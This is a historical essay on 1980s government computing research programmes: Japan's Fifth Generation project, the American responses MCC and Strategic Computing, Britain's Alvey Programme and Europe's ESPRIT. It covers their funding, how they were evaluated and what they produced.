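ESPRIT's link to the Fifth Generation project is weaker than people at the Tokyo conference remembered. Philip Treleaven of University College London, who attended the conference and later advised the Commission, recalls in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* that the government delegations concluded that Japan organised industrial research better and that the project could make it the world leader in computers. He says the Commission set up ESPRIT in response. But Ringrose found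 that a small forecasting group inside the Commission had recommended a European programme of this kind in 1980, a year before the Japanese project was announced. The project did help the Commission win support for ESPRIT, since the 1983 proposal pointed to Japanese and American research plans.

In the United States, William Norris, the founder of the computer maker Control Data, wanted firms to pool their long-term research, but they were very reluctant to share information. According to Texas Monthly's *Is MCC Obsolete?*, Norris recruited them by reminding them of the Japanese plan. In 1982 ten computer and chip companies formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), each paying $500,000 to join, and Congress had to change the antitrust laws to allow for it. While cities competed to house the laboratory, its first head, the former CIA official Bobby Inman, also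 drew attention to what the Los Angeles Times' *Inman to Leave Joint High-Tech Research Effort* called America's "supposed second-place status" in the race.

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, and the writer Pamela McCorduck brought the alarm to a wider public with their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*. Feigenbaum was a pioneer of expert systems, programs that hold a specialist's knowledge as facts and rules. He and McCorduck argued that such programs would dominate computing by the 1990s, and that the United States would fall behind unless it organised a comparable effort. They also put their case to computer hobbyists in Creative Computing's *The fifth generation* (1984), beginning with the ancient Chinese strategist Sun Tzu and the maxim that knowledge is power.

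The US government responded with the Strategic Computing programme, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The programme's plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), opens with military problems. In one, a radar lost its targets when four aircraft approached together and then suddenly split up. Forces in the field could not reprogram it, and doing so at home took several days of emergency work. DARPA wanted computers that could adapt to such surprises, and it planned three demonstrations: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for pilots, and a system to help command a group of warships.

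Japan mattered more when DARPA asked for the money. *Strategic Computing*, Roland's (2002) history of the programme, describes how the agency's director, Robert Cooper, tied the plan both to President Reagan's military build-up and to congressional worries about Japan. Congress was "more exercised by Japan's Fifth Generation program" than the administration or the computer scientists were. *What is DARPA's Strategic Computing Program?* (2019), which quotes this remark, adds that Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book added to Congress's concern.

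### What the project cost and built

MITI spent about 8 billion yen on the first stage, 22 billion on the second, 21 billion from 1989 to 1991, and 3.6 billion on an extra eleventh year. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa 1993) gives the total as 54.15 billion yen, or $417 million. That is about a fifth of the $2 billion that some American companies were each spending on such research every year.

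In August 1984, *Japan's Fifth Generation Project* (Laws, 1984) summarised a New York Times report that the government had halved the planned funding for the second stage to help reduce its deficit. Yearly spending still doubled between the first stage and the second. ICOT dropped or scaled back its work on vision, speech and translation and kept the core work on reasoning. Kazuhiro Fuchi, the research director, said that finding qualified researchers was a bigger problem than money, and that he would have found it hard to spend 100 billion yen.

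ICOT began with a workstation for Prolog programs. Prolog gave programmers no way to specify which parts of a task could run at the same time, so ICOT's researchers designed a new language, KL1. They built a series of parallel machines to run KL1, with their own operating system, and wrote programs on them for chip design, protein analysis, legal reasoning and theorem proving. The theorem prover settled some open problems in algebra, according to *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* (Uchida, 1994).

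The machines reached the planned speed. In 1981 the fastest Prolog systems made about 40,000 inferences per second, and large parallel computers hardly existed. By 1992 ICOT's machines made more than 100 million, at least 2,500 times as many. Warren, who led a rival research group at Bristol, calls this "quite remarkable" in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, though he notes that an inference in KL1 does slightly less work than one in Prolog. He also compares building a whole machine and its operating system around one logic language to climbing Everest or landing on the Moon.

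He also pointed out that any advantage from special hardware was likely to vanish quickly because commercial processors were improving so fast. By 1992 ordinary workstations already equalled ICOT's first machines at running Prolog. In the follow-on project, which moved the software to ordinary computers, KL1 programs ran at 2 million inferences per second on a Sun workstation and 3.7 million on one from Digital Equipment, by Uchida's figures. Furukawa's figures imply about 200,000 per second for each processor of ICOT's parallel machines. These commercial chips were thus ten to nearly twenty times as fast as one of ICOT's, although a program running on one chip avoids the overhead of coordinating hundreds of them.

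Hardly anyone bought or used the project's results. A committee that MITI appointed to assess the project rated the research highly but found it too far from the market for computer companies to sell within a few years. MITI and ICOT released the software free of charge, and about 2,100 people copied it in the first two years or so.

Feigenbaum had raised the alarm in 1983. Ten years later, in *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project*, Feigenbaum and Shrobe (1993) confirmed that the machines ran at the planned speed but reported that all the applications were demonstrations and none was in practical use. The Japanese computer makers had lost interest because there were no applications their customers wanted and because ICOT had committed itself entirely to a language outside the mainstream.

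### Success or failure?

The New York Times gave the best-known verdict on 5 June 1992, in an article reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. It reported that the project was "fizzling to a close", having missed many of its goals and produced nothing that the Japanese computer industry wanted, though it had trained hundreds and perhaps thousands of engineers. Fuchi remarked that critics who had once called him reckless were now blaming him for failing to reach such grand goals.

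Foreign researchers wrote their own evaluations that month, and most were more favourable. Treleaven called the project a major success. He believed it had pushed Japanese companies to take software seriously, and that they overtook the Europeans in software in the 1980s. He also credited the project with making joint precompetitive research the standard method in Europe. He did not think it had been a mistake to base the project on logic alone, since neural networks, the main alternative, were still "a good seven years away" when MITI decided.

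Shapiro agreed that ICOT had reached its technological goals, but he had hoped that by 1992 the superiority of logic programming would be beyond doubt and commercial products would be on their way. The applications proved only that the approach could work. He blamed this partly on ICOT's researchers writing the applications themselves, and thought that people who needed such programs should write them. Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, found that most foreign researchers admired the project's vision and faulted it mainly for building machines that could not compete on the market.

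Almost all of these evaluators had a stake in the work. Treleaven had spent a short period at ICOT, Tick had worked there for a year on an American grant, and Warren hoped to collaborate with it. ICOT's researchers had studied Shapiro's parallel language when they designed theirs. The evaluators understood the technology best, but they were also likely to value an institute that had made their speciality famous.

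Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, explains much of the disagreement by distinguishing the standards used to judge the project. Judged by its economic effect, he wrote, the project would so far be "a total failure", with an impact close to zero. But he thought it wrong to judge basic research that way so early, and he expected a large effect in the long run. Logic machines did not produce that effect, and today's leading AI systems are neural networks that learn from examples.

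A scientist can reasonably call the Fifth Generation a success. But the backers of the European and American programmes had warned that Japan would take over the computer industry, and on that question the newspaper was right.

### Two Japanese challenges

The alarm was persuasive partly because Japan had just succeeded in memory chips. By 1981, after the joint research project of 1976, its firms held 70 percent of the world market for 64K chips. To anxious Europeans, the Fifth Generation looked like a repeat of that success, but the two projects had little in common beyond the ministry and some of the companies behind them.

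| | Chip project (from 1976) | Fifth Generation (from 1982) |
|---|---|---|
| Government money | about $121 million | about $417 million |
| Who did the research | The five largest computer and chip firms | An institute with staff on loan from firms |
| Goal | Denser versions of a product already on sale | A new kind of computer |
| Customers at the start | Every computer maker | None |
| Result | Large gains in world market share | Working prototypes and free software |

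Memory chips are a standard product, and every buyer wanted more storage at a lower price. The firms doing the research already had factories and a home market that the government partly closed to foreigners. Each of these conditions helped turn research into sales, and the Fifth Generation had none of them. It cost more than three times as much as the memory chip research, so the size of its budget did not show how serious a threat it was.

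### What could anyone have known in 1982?

Nobody in 1982 could have known that commercial processors would overtake ICOT's machines. But four facts available at the time should have shown that the plan was a research project, unlike Japan's gains in chips.

The Fifth Generation project had a public timetable that ended in a prototype after ten years, so even complete success would not have put products on sale before the 1990s. It also started from a low base, because Prolog systems were slow and nobody in the world had solved the problem of building a parallel machine with a thousand processors. The project depended on software, where Japan was weak. Treleaven judged at the Tokyo conference that Japanese software was a long way behind Japanese hardware, and far behind American and European software too. MITI had also said that it wanted to contribute to world science, and it invited foreigners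 to join, which is hard to reconcile with a secret plan to seize a market.

In *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (1983), the British AI researcher Margaret Boden wrote that progress in her field would not depend on the Japanese project's success. The same year, a reviewer in The New York Review of Books predicted the project's outcome almost exactly. He expected Japan to build remarkable hardware, but he called the prospects of machines that truly judge, reason and understand "very dim".

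The best argument for alarm was that Japan had won most of the memory market in about half a decade, so a government that waited for the trade figures might act too late. This was a good reason to fund some research as insurance and watch Japan's progress closely, but not to treat a ten-year plan as a lead already won. It was also a reason to reassess the threat when better evidence arrived, which soon happened. The Council approved ESPRIT in February 1984, and by August newspapers had reported that Japan had halved the second stage and that ICOT could not find enough researchers. An official of Fujitsu, Japan's largest computer company, had summed up the industry's view by saying that the project would produce technology for the 1990s, but "we need products for our customers before the 1990s."

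### How the American responses turned out

MCC disappointed most of its members. Its best work was on chip packaging and the wiring between chips. Its software work went badly because of a problem that ICOT also had. From 1985 to 1988 MCC's researchers wrote 70 percent of their chip-design programs in LISP, the language that American AI researchers preferred, but none of the member companies adopted it. A new software industry soon made the programs redundant. An executive of Honeywell, a founding member, told Texas Monthly that his company had spent more than $16 million in the early years and "didn't get anything for it".

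MCC and ICOT staffed their research in opposite ways, and neither got it into products. MCC's founders had expected the member companies to lend it researchers, who would then take the results back with them. The companies would not lend their best people, so Inman hired 90 percent of his researchers elsewhere. This got him better researchers but cut MCC's link to the firms, whose managers often left its reports unread. ICOT used staff lent by Japanese companies. Warren considered the constant turnover a handicap, though he thought the returning engineers had taken useful experience back to their employers.

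Inman resigned in 1986, and within months Lockheed, Unisys and Allied-Signal decided to leave MCC, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lockheed said it is leaving a high-tech consortium* (1987). By the mid-1990s, nearly 40 percent of MCC's budget came from government, and Texas Monthly wrote that the Japanese threat had "proved insubstantial". The direct benefits went mostly to Austin, Texas, which had won the laboratory and with it a reputation that helped attract chip makers. More than 200 American research consortia followed MCC's example, according to the IC² Institute's *R&D Collaboration on Trial*.

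Sematech worked on chip manufacturing, where Japan's gains were real. It had 14 member companies and a budget of $225 million a year, of which the federal government paid $100 million, according to the National Academies' *The Government Role in Civilian Technology* (1992). Its annual budget was thus more than half of what Japan spent on the Fifth Generation project over eleven years.

DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on Strategic Computing between 1983 and 1993, more than twice the total cost of the Japanese project that had helped to justify it. Roland concludes that the programme never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised, although it had remarkable technical successes. Its managers dropped the weak parts, kept the work on fast parallel computers, and renamed the result "high performance computing". Roland's account suggests that this freedom to change course was the programme's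 main advantage over ICOT, whose phases and milestones Warren thought far too rigid for basic research.

In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, a review of Roland's book, Bowen points out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web in the same years with virtually no financial support, and wonders what would have happened if DARPA had spent the money on networks. Bowen has the benefit of hindsight. The web also ran on the internet, which grew out of a network that DARPA funded in the 1960s and 1970s without being prompted by fear of a Japanese rival.

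## What did Britain's Alvey Programme achieve?

The Alvey Programme paid for much sound research and left Britain with more trained computer scientists, but the companies it was meant to strengthen kept losing ground. The government had promised more when Patrick Jenkin, the industry secretary, announced the programme on 28 April 1983. He said it would secure British industry's access to "the products and processes on which our future prosperity depends", according to Hansard (1983), the record of parliamentary debates. He added that industry's involvement would ensure that Britain fully exploited the results.

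### How officials and firms designed it

Alvey began partly as an attempt to prevent a cut in research funding. In September 1981, a month before the British mission to Tokyo, the engineering board of the Science and Engineering Research Council planned to cut its spending on microelectronics by a quarter over five years. Keliher (1987) reports in *Policy-Making in Information Technology*, a thesis that draws on sixty-one interviews, that Laurence Clarke of GEC and David Thomas of the council's Rutherford Appleton Laboratory tried to stop the cut by proposing a large national programme, similar to ESPRIT, that would need more money. The news from Tokyo made it much easier to win support for their proposal.

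In January 1982 Clarke chaired a four-day workshop at Abingdon, near Oxford, where academics and officials drafted a £250 million programme centred on artificial intelligence. Executives who heard the plan later that month agreed that Britain needed a programme but complained that nobody had consulted them. Kenneth Baker, the minister for information technology, then appointed the committee led by John Alvey.

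By then officials had settled on joint precompetitive research, with the government paying half the firms' costs, and Ringrose found that the committee considered no other form of support. The officials who persuaded Alvey to triple his £100 million figure worked in the department that would run the programme, so they had an interest in its size.

Alvey himself had wanted to start from the market. He recalled arguing for this for about an hour at the first meeting, then giving up and agreeing to talk about technologies. Ostler (1990), in *The Alvey Programme*, quotes him from a memoir by Brian Oakley, the programme's director, and the journalist Kenneth Owen. The committee's report, finished in September 1982, contained no analysis of costs and benefits. One adviser at the centre of government told Keliher that it did not state its objectives clearly enough. Its stated aim, to mobilise Britain's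 technical strengths, was so vague that almost any research programme could claim to have met it.

One of the four chosen technologies was artificial intelligence, which its supporters called "intelligent knowledge-based systems", or IKBS. In 1973 the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill had written a very negative review of the field that put its real benefits at least 25 years away. The academics who tried to revive the field in 1981 invented the new name so that his verdict would not count against them. Georghiou, who worked on the official evaluation of the programme, calls IKBS possibly one of the most obviously committee-designed terms ever.

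The committee then shifted the plan away from artificial intelligence. The table compares the Abingdon draft, the committee's plan and the public money that participants eventually received, in millions of pounds. The figures for the two plans are total costs, while the last column excludes the firms' own contributions.

| Area | Abingdon draft | Committee's plan | Public money received |
|---|---|---|---|
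| Chips, including design software | 110 | 115 | 64.9 |
| Software engineering | 30 | 70 | 26.5 |
| Intelligent knowledge-based systems | 30 | 26 | 20.0 |
| Human-machine interface | 5 | 44 | 25.8 |
| Large demonstration projects | 30 | 58 | 20.3 |
| Other | 45 | 39 | 18.9 |
| Total | 250 | 352 | 176.4 |

Keliher attributes the changes to log-rolling. Derek Roberts of GEC led the chip makers on the committee, and Philip Hughes of the software company Logica led the software supporters. The two groups could not agree on priorities, so the committee more than doubled the money for software while still leaving chips with the largest share.

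### Who paid, and who received the money

The cabinet nearly rejected the programme. Jenkin told Ringrose that Geoffrey Howe, the chancellor, had called it "basically a dead duck", and that Margaret Thatcher berated Jenkin for an hour when he presented it. Jenkin asked Arnold Weinstock, the head of GEC, to assure her that industry would pay its share, and she approved the programme two weeks later. GEC later received more of the money than any other firm.

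Thatcher also changed the funding terms. The committee had wanted the government to pay 90 percent of the cost of industrial projects whose results would spread widely. Ministers thought a firm that risked only a tenth of the cost would not manage the work carefully, so they limited the government's share to 50 percent for every firm. The worry was reasonable for large companies, but many small ones could not find the other half. Only about 50 small firms took part, and they received little funding.

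The government's share was about £200 million. According to Keliher, £110 million finally came from the industry department, £40 million from the Ministry of Defence and £50 million from the research council. The committee's plan had the ministry paying £20 million more and the industry department £20 million less.

Departments had to find all of this within their existing budgets. According to figures that Ringrose reproduces, the industry department's spending on Alvey rose from £5.5 million in 1984–85 to a planned £28.5 million in 1986–87, while its other research spending on information technology fell from £35.7 million to £14.9 million. The combined total rose only from about £41 million to about £43 million. On these figures, most of the department's Alvey money replaced support it was already giving to the industry.

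The directorate, the small office that ran the programme, chose its projects quickly. It had approved 192 by July 1985 (Hansard, 1985), out of an eventual 198. Thomas, who directed the artificial intelligence work, told Ringrose that the directorate lost any money it did not spend. GEC was often slow to submit proposals, so some of the money planned for chips went to artificial intelligence researchers, whose proposals were ready.

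Three large firms, GEC (£22.9 million), ICL (£14.7 million) and Plessey (£10.5 million), still received about 45 percent of everything paid to firms. All three had members on the Alvey committee and lent staff to the directorate.

Some of the people in charge doubted that this money changed what the firms did. Robert Morland, who directed the chip research, told Ringrose that some of GEC's grants "might as well have been poured down a hole", because GEC used them to support its own private projects. Bill Fawcett, who also directed it, saw a problem with the alternative too, saying that if the programme paid GEC and Plessey for work they would not otherwise do, then either the programme or the firms had "got something wrong".

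An official in the industry department told Keliher that the large companies would probably have done the chip research anyway, with their own money or the Ministry of Defence's. He was not neutral, since his division had sided with the software firms, but the ministry had been considering fully funding a chip programme of its own before it joined Alvey instead. Alvey therefore probably made the least difference in chips, the largest part of the programme.

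### What the evaluators found

The industry department and the research council commissioned researchers from the universities of Manchester and Sussex to evaluate the programme. They followed it from 1983 to 1990, studying the work as it happened. This let them question people before memories faded and reputations became fixed, but a real-time evaluation has to end before research that is years from the market can lead to many sales. *Evaluation of the Alvey programme for advanced information technology* (Guy, 1991) reports the results.

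According to Georghiou, the programme largely met its technical aims and partly met its structural ones. It created a large community of researchers and gave firms and universities a pattern for working together. The overall conclusion was still downbeat because GEC, Plessey and other leading participants were losing ground.

Alvey had more technical success with individual projects than with its goals for whole technologies. The chip programme aimed to give all British manufacturers a common technology and shared design software, but Ringrose reports that it produced neither. The software programme aimed at an "Information Systems Factory", a disciplined method for producing software from start to finish. Nobody built one, though the programme kept Britain at the leading edge in formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking programs. The electronic mail system for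 participants also failed, because very few of them used it.

Cooperation between firms and universities was also uneven. Many of the joint projects were "uncle" projects, in which academics did the work and a firm supervised it without investing anything. In software engineering, universities and polytechnics took part in projects 109 times, but only 45 of those projects included a firm as a participant. Georghiou reports that academics in artificial intelligence were particularly critical of their industrial partners, and that few firms were willing or able to exploit the results.

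Buying British made things worse for some researchers. The directorate bought an untried GEC computer, the Series 63, in bulk for its researchers, purely out of patriotism. Oakley later called the purchase "an expensive mistake", and the artificial intelligence researchers suffered most from it. Georghiou mentions a project that was delayed because it had to use British hardware far inferior to its American rival.

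Parliament's auditors, the National Audit Office, published a value-for-money report, *The Alvey Programme for Advanced Information Technology*, in March 1988, even before the evaluators reported. The directorate had announced its first major project only in April 1984, so research five years from the market could not have led to sales by March 1988.

### What became of the firms

The chip programme's planners had hoped that British manufacturers would combine around a shared technology. They did combine, but through takeovers unrelated to Alvey. Plessey bought Ferranti's chip business, and in 1989 GEC and the German company Siemens bought Plessey. GEC thus acquired all the chip research that Alvey had paid for. Ostler wrote in 1990 that Britain had less of a chip industry than when the programme began. GEC later sold its defence business, renamed itself Marconi, invested heavily in telecommunications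 equipment and came close to bankruptcy in 2002.

ICL, Britain's national champion in computing, led Flagship, one of the larger Alvey projects, which worked on new computer architectures. The British telecommunications firm STC bought ICL in 1984. In 1990, seven years after British officials launched Alvey for fear of Japanese computers, STC sold 80 percent of ICL to Fujitsu, Japan's largest computer company.

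The British government founded the chip maker Inmos in 1978 and sold its stake to Thorn EMI in 1984. In 1989 Inmos passed to the Franco-Italian chip maker SGS-Thomson. Its fate is not evidence for or against the Alvey Programme, because the company barely took part. Its managing director sat on the Alvey committee, but Inmos made standard chips and the programme paid for research on custom ones.

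The decline of GEC and Plessey does not prove that Alvey's research was bad either. GEC's £22.9 million of public money, spread over five years, came to about £4.6 million a year, less than half a percent of its 1984 defence sales alone, which were £1,100 million. Such a small sum could hardly have rescued or ruined the company. The promise ministers made in 1983 was out of proportion to the sum they were spending.

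### How strong are the claims for long-run benefits?

Vodafone is the best-known success credited to Alvey, but the programme cannot have been the reason Racal, a maker of military radios, entered the cellular business. Racal won its cellular licence in 1982, before the government approved Alvey, and launched its cellular telephone service as Vodafone in 1985, less than a year after the directorate announced its first major project. Racal also led a large Alvey demonstration project on mobile information systems, which Georghiou calls an important step towards Vodafone. The dates make this hard to accept, though the research may have helped Racal's engineers later.

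Georghiou also points out that Microsoft was applying Alvey's work on object-oriented programming 25 years later. Object-oriented programs are built from self-contained units that combine data with the operations on it. Norwegian researchers had developed the idea in the 1960s, and Xerox PARC, an American laboratory, had extended it in the 1970s. Alvey's researchers backed a good idea early, but Microsoft would very probably have found it without them.

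Georghiou's claim that Alvey was the model for ESPRIT is doubtful too, because the influence ran in both directions. Clarke and Thomas had wanted a British programme in the style of ESPRIT, and the two programmes shared several planners.

The evidence that Alvey added trained researchers is much better, because people with different interests agree on it. Oakley credits the programme with a pool of highly skilled technologists. Arnold, who reviewed the artificial intelligence work, found that it had strengthened academic research and begun to build some capability in industry. Ringrose, who is far more critical, also reports that the programme increased the number of academics in the field. But the research council had drawn up its own artificial intelligence programme in 1981 and might have gone ahead with it if the cabinet had rejected Alvey. Alvey probably made the research community larger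 and brought it together sooner, though some of the growth would have happened anyway.

### Why research support was not enough

Oakley ran the programme until 1987 and later tried to explain why it had launched so few successful products. In the abstract of *Look Back in Alvey* (Oakley), he argues that public support for research cannot build a high-technology industry unless firms also have good conditions for turning inventions into products. He puts much of the blame on high interest rates, which discouraged investment in Britain for many years. He thinks governments should also provide education, training and good communications networks.

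Oakley openly admitted his mistakes, though he had an obvious reason to look for the causes of the trouble outside his own programme. In his memoir he regrets spending too much on chips and too little on chip-design software, and not taking the "uncle" projects seriously enough. Ostler thinks he accepted blame too readily, often without working out how much harm an error had done.

Interest rates cannot be the whole explanation, because some of the obstacles were inside the companies. Ostler, who had helped to run the successor programme, found that industrial researchers could work for years without a clear link to senior managers or product developers. University researchers, who had to find their next grant, paid more attention to the market.

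Georghiou's diagnosis overlaps with Oakley's. He writes that the government confined the programme to precompetitive research and did little to involve users, train enough people or provide long-term capital.

Politicians saw part of this problem on the day of the announcement. The Alvey committee had asked for 780 more graduates in information technology and related subjects, but peers from two opposition parties complained that the government's statement did not mention education. Lord Avebury asked whether the government would provide the extra graduates, and the minister, Lord Trefgarne, promised to write to him.

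### Why there was no second Alvey

In early 1986 the directorate set up a committee under Sir Austin Bide, chairman of the drug company Glaxo, to plan what should follow. That November the committee proposed a five-year programme of about £1 billion, of which the government would pay £425 million. Just over half of the total was for research. The rest would help firms develop new products and services, with the government paying about a quarter of the cost, as Stansell reports in *U.K. Panel Seeks $1.5 Billion to Extend Alvey Computro Project*. This development funding addressed the first programme's main weakness, the gap between research and sales.

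The Bide committee's proposal had its own weakness, because officials from the industry department drafted the report and many of them could expect to run the new programme. Bide told Ringrose that the officials "had already decided what they were going to do" before his committee started work.

By then ministers had a European alternative. In October 1985 a junior industry minister, John Butcher, told the Commons that the government would weigh any successor to Alvey against European proposals for joint research, according to Hansard (1985). Geoffrey Pattie, the minister for information technology, called the British market "puny in world terms" and hoped for alliances with European firms. The Commission wanted a second phase of ESPRIT about three times the size of the first. Bide saw ESPRIT as almost a competitor to his own proposal, since both would pay for similar research by similar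 firms. His committee argued that Britain needed a national programme to get the most out of the European one, but it also wanted to steer some projects away from ESPRIT.

In June 1987 David Young became industry secretary. He was a businessman who favoured European programmes and wanted the state to do less for industry. He held back his response to Bide's proposal and approved ESPRIT's second phase.

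Timothy Walker, who directed the much smaller programme that eventually followed Alvey, made the best case for stopping. He argued that if Alvey had lowered the barriers to collaboration, it had done its job, and if it had not, trying again would not help. This assumes that five years were enough to find out and that collaboration was the whole purpose, whereas Jenkin had promised Parliament products and jobs. Ostler objected that when a government creates a research community and then withdraws most of its funding, researchers become less certain that their work has a future.

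Alvey's successor had less than £60 million of public money over three years, compared with Alvey's £200 million over five. Its yearly funding was less than half of Alvey's and under a quarter of what Bide's committee had asked for. Stricter rules also limited how much money firms could receive. By 1990 few companies were taking up the grants, so the habit of joint research that Alvey was supposed to have created depended at least partly on the subsidy.

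## What did ESPRIT achieve?

ESPRIT ran until 1998, ten years after Alvey ended. It persuaded European electronics companies, which had mostly looked for partners in America, to work with one another, and some of its projects contributed to lasting standards and products. It did not make the European industry competitive, which was its backers' stated reason for funding it.

### The money and who received it

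Public funding for ESPRIT's first phase amounted to 3 percent of the Community's research spending in the field. The Commission's figure of 6 percent counted the phase's full cost of 300 million ECU a year. Participants paid half of that themselves, and they would have spent some of that money on research anyway.

The first phase eventually included 226 projects. According to Sandholtz, the average project had about five partners, three or four of them firms. British organisations took part in 158 projects, French ones in 157, German ones in 133 and Italian ones in 94. Portugal was represented in 14 and Luxembourg in one.

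The Twelve took part in 70 percent of the projects and received half of the Community money, an average of 31 million ECU per company over the whole phase. Their share in the pilot phase had been about 70 percent. Firms with fewer than 500 employees took part in 65 percent of the projects but received only 14 percent of the money. The large firms had been wary of small partners, fearing they would get the large firms' technology and contribute little in return.

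Some of the Community's money replaced national money. In a report to parliament, the Bundesregierung (1990), Germany's federal government, calculated that German participants had received 680 million marks from ESPRIT between 1984 and 1988, about a fifth of what they got from Bonn and Brussels together. The government had sharply cut or ended its own grants for subjects it thought Europe could handle better, including office systems, mainframe computers and computer-aided design. It also started funding new subjects, such as parallel processing and artificial intelligence, so German researchers as a group did not necessarily lose funding. Because of the cuts, adding ESPRIT's budget to what governments were already spending could overstate total public funding.

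### What the participants told the reviewers

The Commission had promised a review halfway through the first phase and appointed three outsiders to carry it out. The chairman, A. E. Pannenborg, had worked for Philips and André Danzin for Thomson, both among the Twelve. Danzin had also advised the Commission on information technology. The third reviewer came from the Fraunhofer institutes, Germany's applied research organisation. The reviewers spoke to representatives of 131 organisations and sent a questionnaire to 477 participants, of whom 238 replied.

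| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Would you do this work without ESPRIT? | Yes, at a reduced level: 70.0%. No: 24.1% |
| Has ESPRIT made your objectives more ambitious? | A lot more: 16.9%. Yes: 67.6% |
| Has ESPRIT changed the speed of your research? | Faster: 29.9%. No change: 36.8%. Slower: 32.9% |
| Do partners exchange information freely? | Excellent: 34.1%. Good: 59.0%. Little: 5.4% |
| Did you have to recruit staff for the project? | Yes: 64.7% |

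The first answer is the most direct evidence on additionality. About a quarter of the respondents said they would not have done the work at all, so for them the grant caused the research. Another 70 percent said they would have done some of it anyway, but the questionnaire did not ask how much, so this group could include firms that would have done nine-tenths of the work and firms that would have done one-tenth. Participants had a reason to exaggerate their need for the money, which makes it more credible that so many would have done some of the work without it.

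ESPRIT's backers had argued that Europe was losing a race, but slightly more participants said the programme had slowed their research than said it had speeded it up. Respondents estimated that travel and coordination added 10 to 20 percent to costs. Research that a firm could do alone for 1 million ECU would therefore cost 1.1 to 1.2 million with foreign partners, of which the Community would pay half and the firm 550,000 to 600,000. Accepting a delay in return for that saving is a good bargain in long-term research but may be a poor one in chips, where a new generation came out about every three years.

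The survey also left out unsuccessful applicants, although about three out of four proposals in the two main calls of the first phase failed. Participants complained that applying was expensive, but nobody counted what the unsuccessful applicants had spent on their proposals.

At the end of 1986 the Commission reported that 179 of the 201 projects then running were on schedule. Outside experts checked progress every six months, so this count is probably accurate, but it measures progress against milestones that the consortia had proposed themselves. At that time the programme employed an estimated 2,900 researchers and had 240 industrial partners, 130 with fewer than 500 employees, according to the Commission of the European Communities' *Esprit The first phase* (1987).

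Pannenborg also chaired the final review of the first phase, which drew on 210 interviews and 949 completed questionnaires. Ninety percent of participants said that working with foreign partners had gone well or adequately. Fewer thought that the programme had met its technical objectives well or adequately. The share was more than 60 percent in advanced information processing and computer-integrated manufacturing, but only about 40 percent in software, microelectronics and office systems. Asked about benefits, 70 percent of participants named better know-how and 47 percent named new products.

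The reviewers found that contract negotiations took too long and payments often came late. Some consortia were too large. About six partners seemed to be the practical limit, but one manufacturing project had twenty. Participants could not easily see one another's results because the communications network was inadequate. The reviewers also thought the Commission should have stopped more of the projects that were producing nothing. In microelectronics, where Europe's lag was most serious, they found the goals too ambitious for the money and the projects spread over too many technologies.

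The reviewers also found that the early work plans, which the major firms had drawn up themselves, did not cover the technologies most relevant to those firms' core business. The firms had refused Davignon's suggestion of joint manufacturing, and it is not surprising that they then offered to share research on subjects that mattered less to them. Companies have good reason to keep their most valuable research from rivals, so a programme that requires rivals to share will tend to attract their second-best projects.

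### What the projects produced

The Commission described many technical achievements of the first phase. One project designed a gate array, a chip with rows of ready-made logic circuits that the manufacturer wires up to suit each customer. It had 10,000 of these circuits, with lines two thousandths of a millimetre wide, and Siemens was building a 100 million ECU production line for such chips. Plessey used another project's method for stacking layers of metal wiring in a chip with 200,000 elements. A Belgian institute released a compiler for Prolog, the logic language from which Japan's Fifth Generation researchers had started. It translated programs into faster machine code than any other Prolog compiler in the world, and it did not need a special machine.

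The Portable Common Tool Environment was the largest project of the pilot phase. In the 1980s, the tools programmers used to write, test and keep track of their programs usually ran on only one make of computer. The project defined a common layer between the tools and the machine, so that any tool could run on any computer that had the layer. German firms criticised it at first and then joined in. By 1992 Bull and the American companies Digital Equipment and Hewlett-Packard were selling versions of it, and IBM had adopted a platform based on it.

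Another project, Herode, worked on the office document architecture, a standard that would let people open and edit a document with text and images on any make of computer. The International Standards Organization and the European association of computer manufacturers both adopted the standard.

Neither standard lasted. Offices began exchanging documents in formats developed by the American firms Microsoft and Adobe, and programmers chose other tools. Agreement among manufacturers and standards committees was not enough when customers were already buying other products.

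ESPRIT had much more success with a video standard. The Commission of the European Communities' *ESPRIT 1991/92* (1992) credits the COMIS project with developing the coding system in the international standard ISO 11172, known as MPEG-1. Later MPEG standards were used in DVDs and digital television. An international committee that included Japanese and American companies wrote MPEG-1, so ESPRIT deserves at most part of the credit.

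By the end of 1988, the Commission counted 166 "major results" from 130 of the 226 projects. Of these results, 42 had contributed to products or services already on sale and 48 to products still in development. By mid-1992 the total, which now included projects from the later phases, was 721. Of those, 417 had contributed directly to products or services, 72 to international standards, and 232 to tools and methods in use outside the programme. Each result counts equally in these totals, whether it led to a product that sold in millions or one that hardly anyone bought.

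The products the Commission singled out in 1992 included CD-I and the T9000. CD-I was a Philips player that showed text, pictures and video from a compact disc on a television set, and it sold poorly. The T9000 was a processor from the British chip maker Inmos that could easily be linked with others to form a parallel computer. Earlier chips in this line, known as the transputer, had led to the founding of two German computer firms, but the line ended in the 1990s.

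A third was Apple's Newton, a pocket computer with an ARM processor. The Commission overstated ESPRIT's role when it wrote that the programme had developed this chip, mainly from the results of a project called MULTIWORKS. According to Archives of IT's *Arm marks 40 years since the development of its first microchip*, Steve Furber and Sophie Wilson designed the original ARM at Acorn, a small Cambridge computer maker. They had a working chip in 1985, three years before the Council approved the second phase of ESPRIT, which included MULTIWORKS. ESPRIT may have helped Acorn improve a design it already had. The Newton had limited success, according to Business Weekly's *40 years of the ARM chip*, but ARM's designs later went into an estimated 250 billion chips. The Community's spending on microprocessors was meant to build up local manufacturing, but the technology became completely globalised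 anyway, a lesson Smith (2021) finds discouraging in *Europe's Big Tech Bet*.

The best case for ESPRIT is probably lithography, the process of printing circuits onto silicon with light. The Dutch company ASM-L, now called ASML, brought out a machine that used deep ultraviolet light to print details as small as 0.18 thousandths of a millimetre, and the Commission called it a direct outcome of an ESPRIT project. Another project developed the optical system, with the German companies Zeiss making the lens and Heraeus the quartz glass. Hoechst, Siemens and others worked on the light-sensitive coatings. ASML later became the world's leading maker of lithography machines. Because these partners needed one another's products and did not compete, they had much less reason to hold back their best research than Siemens and Philips had when they worked together on chips. It is unknown whether ASML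 would have reached the same point without the grants.

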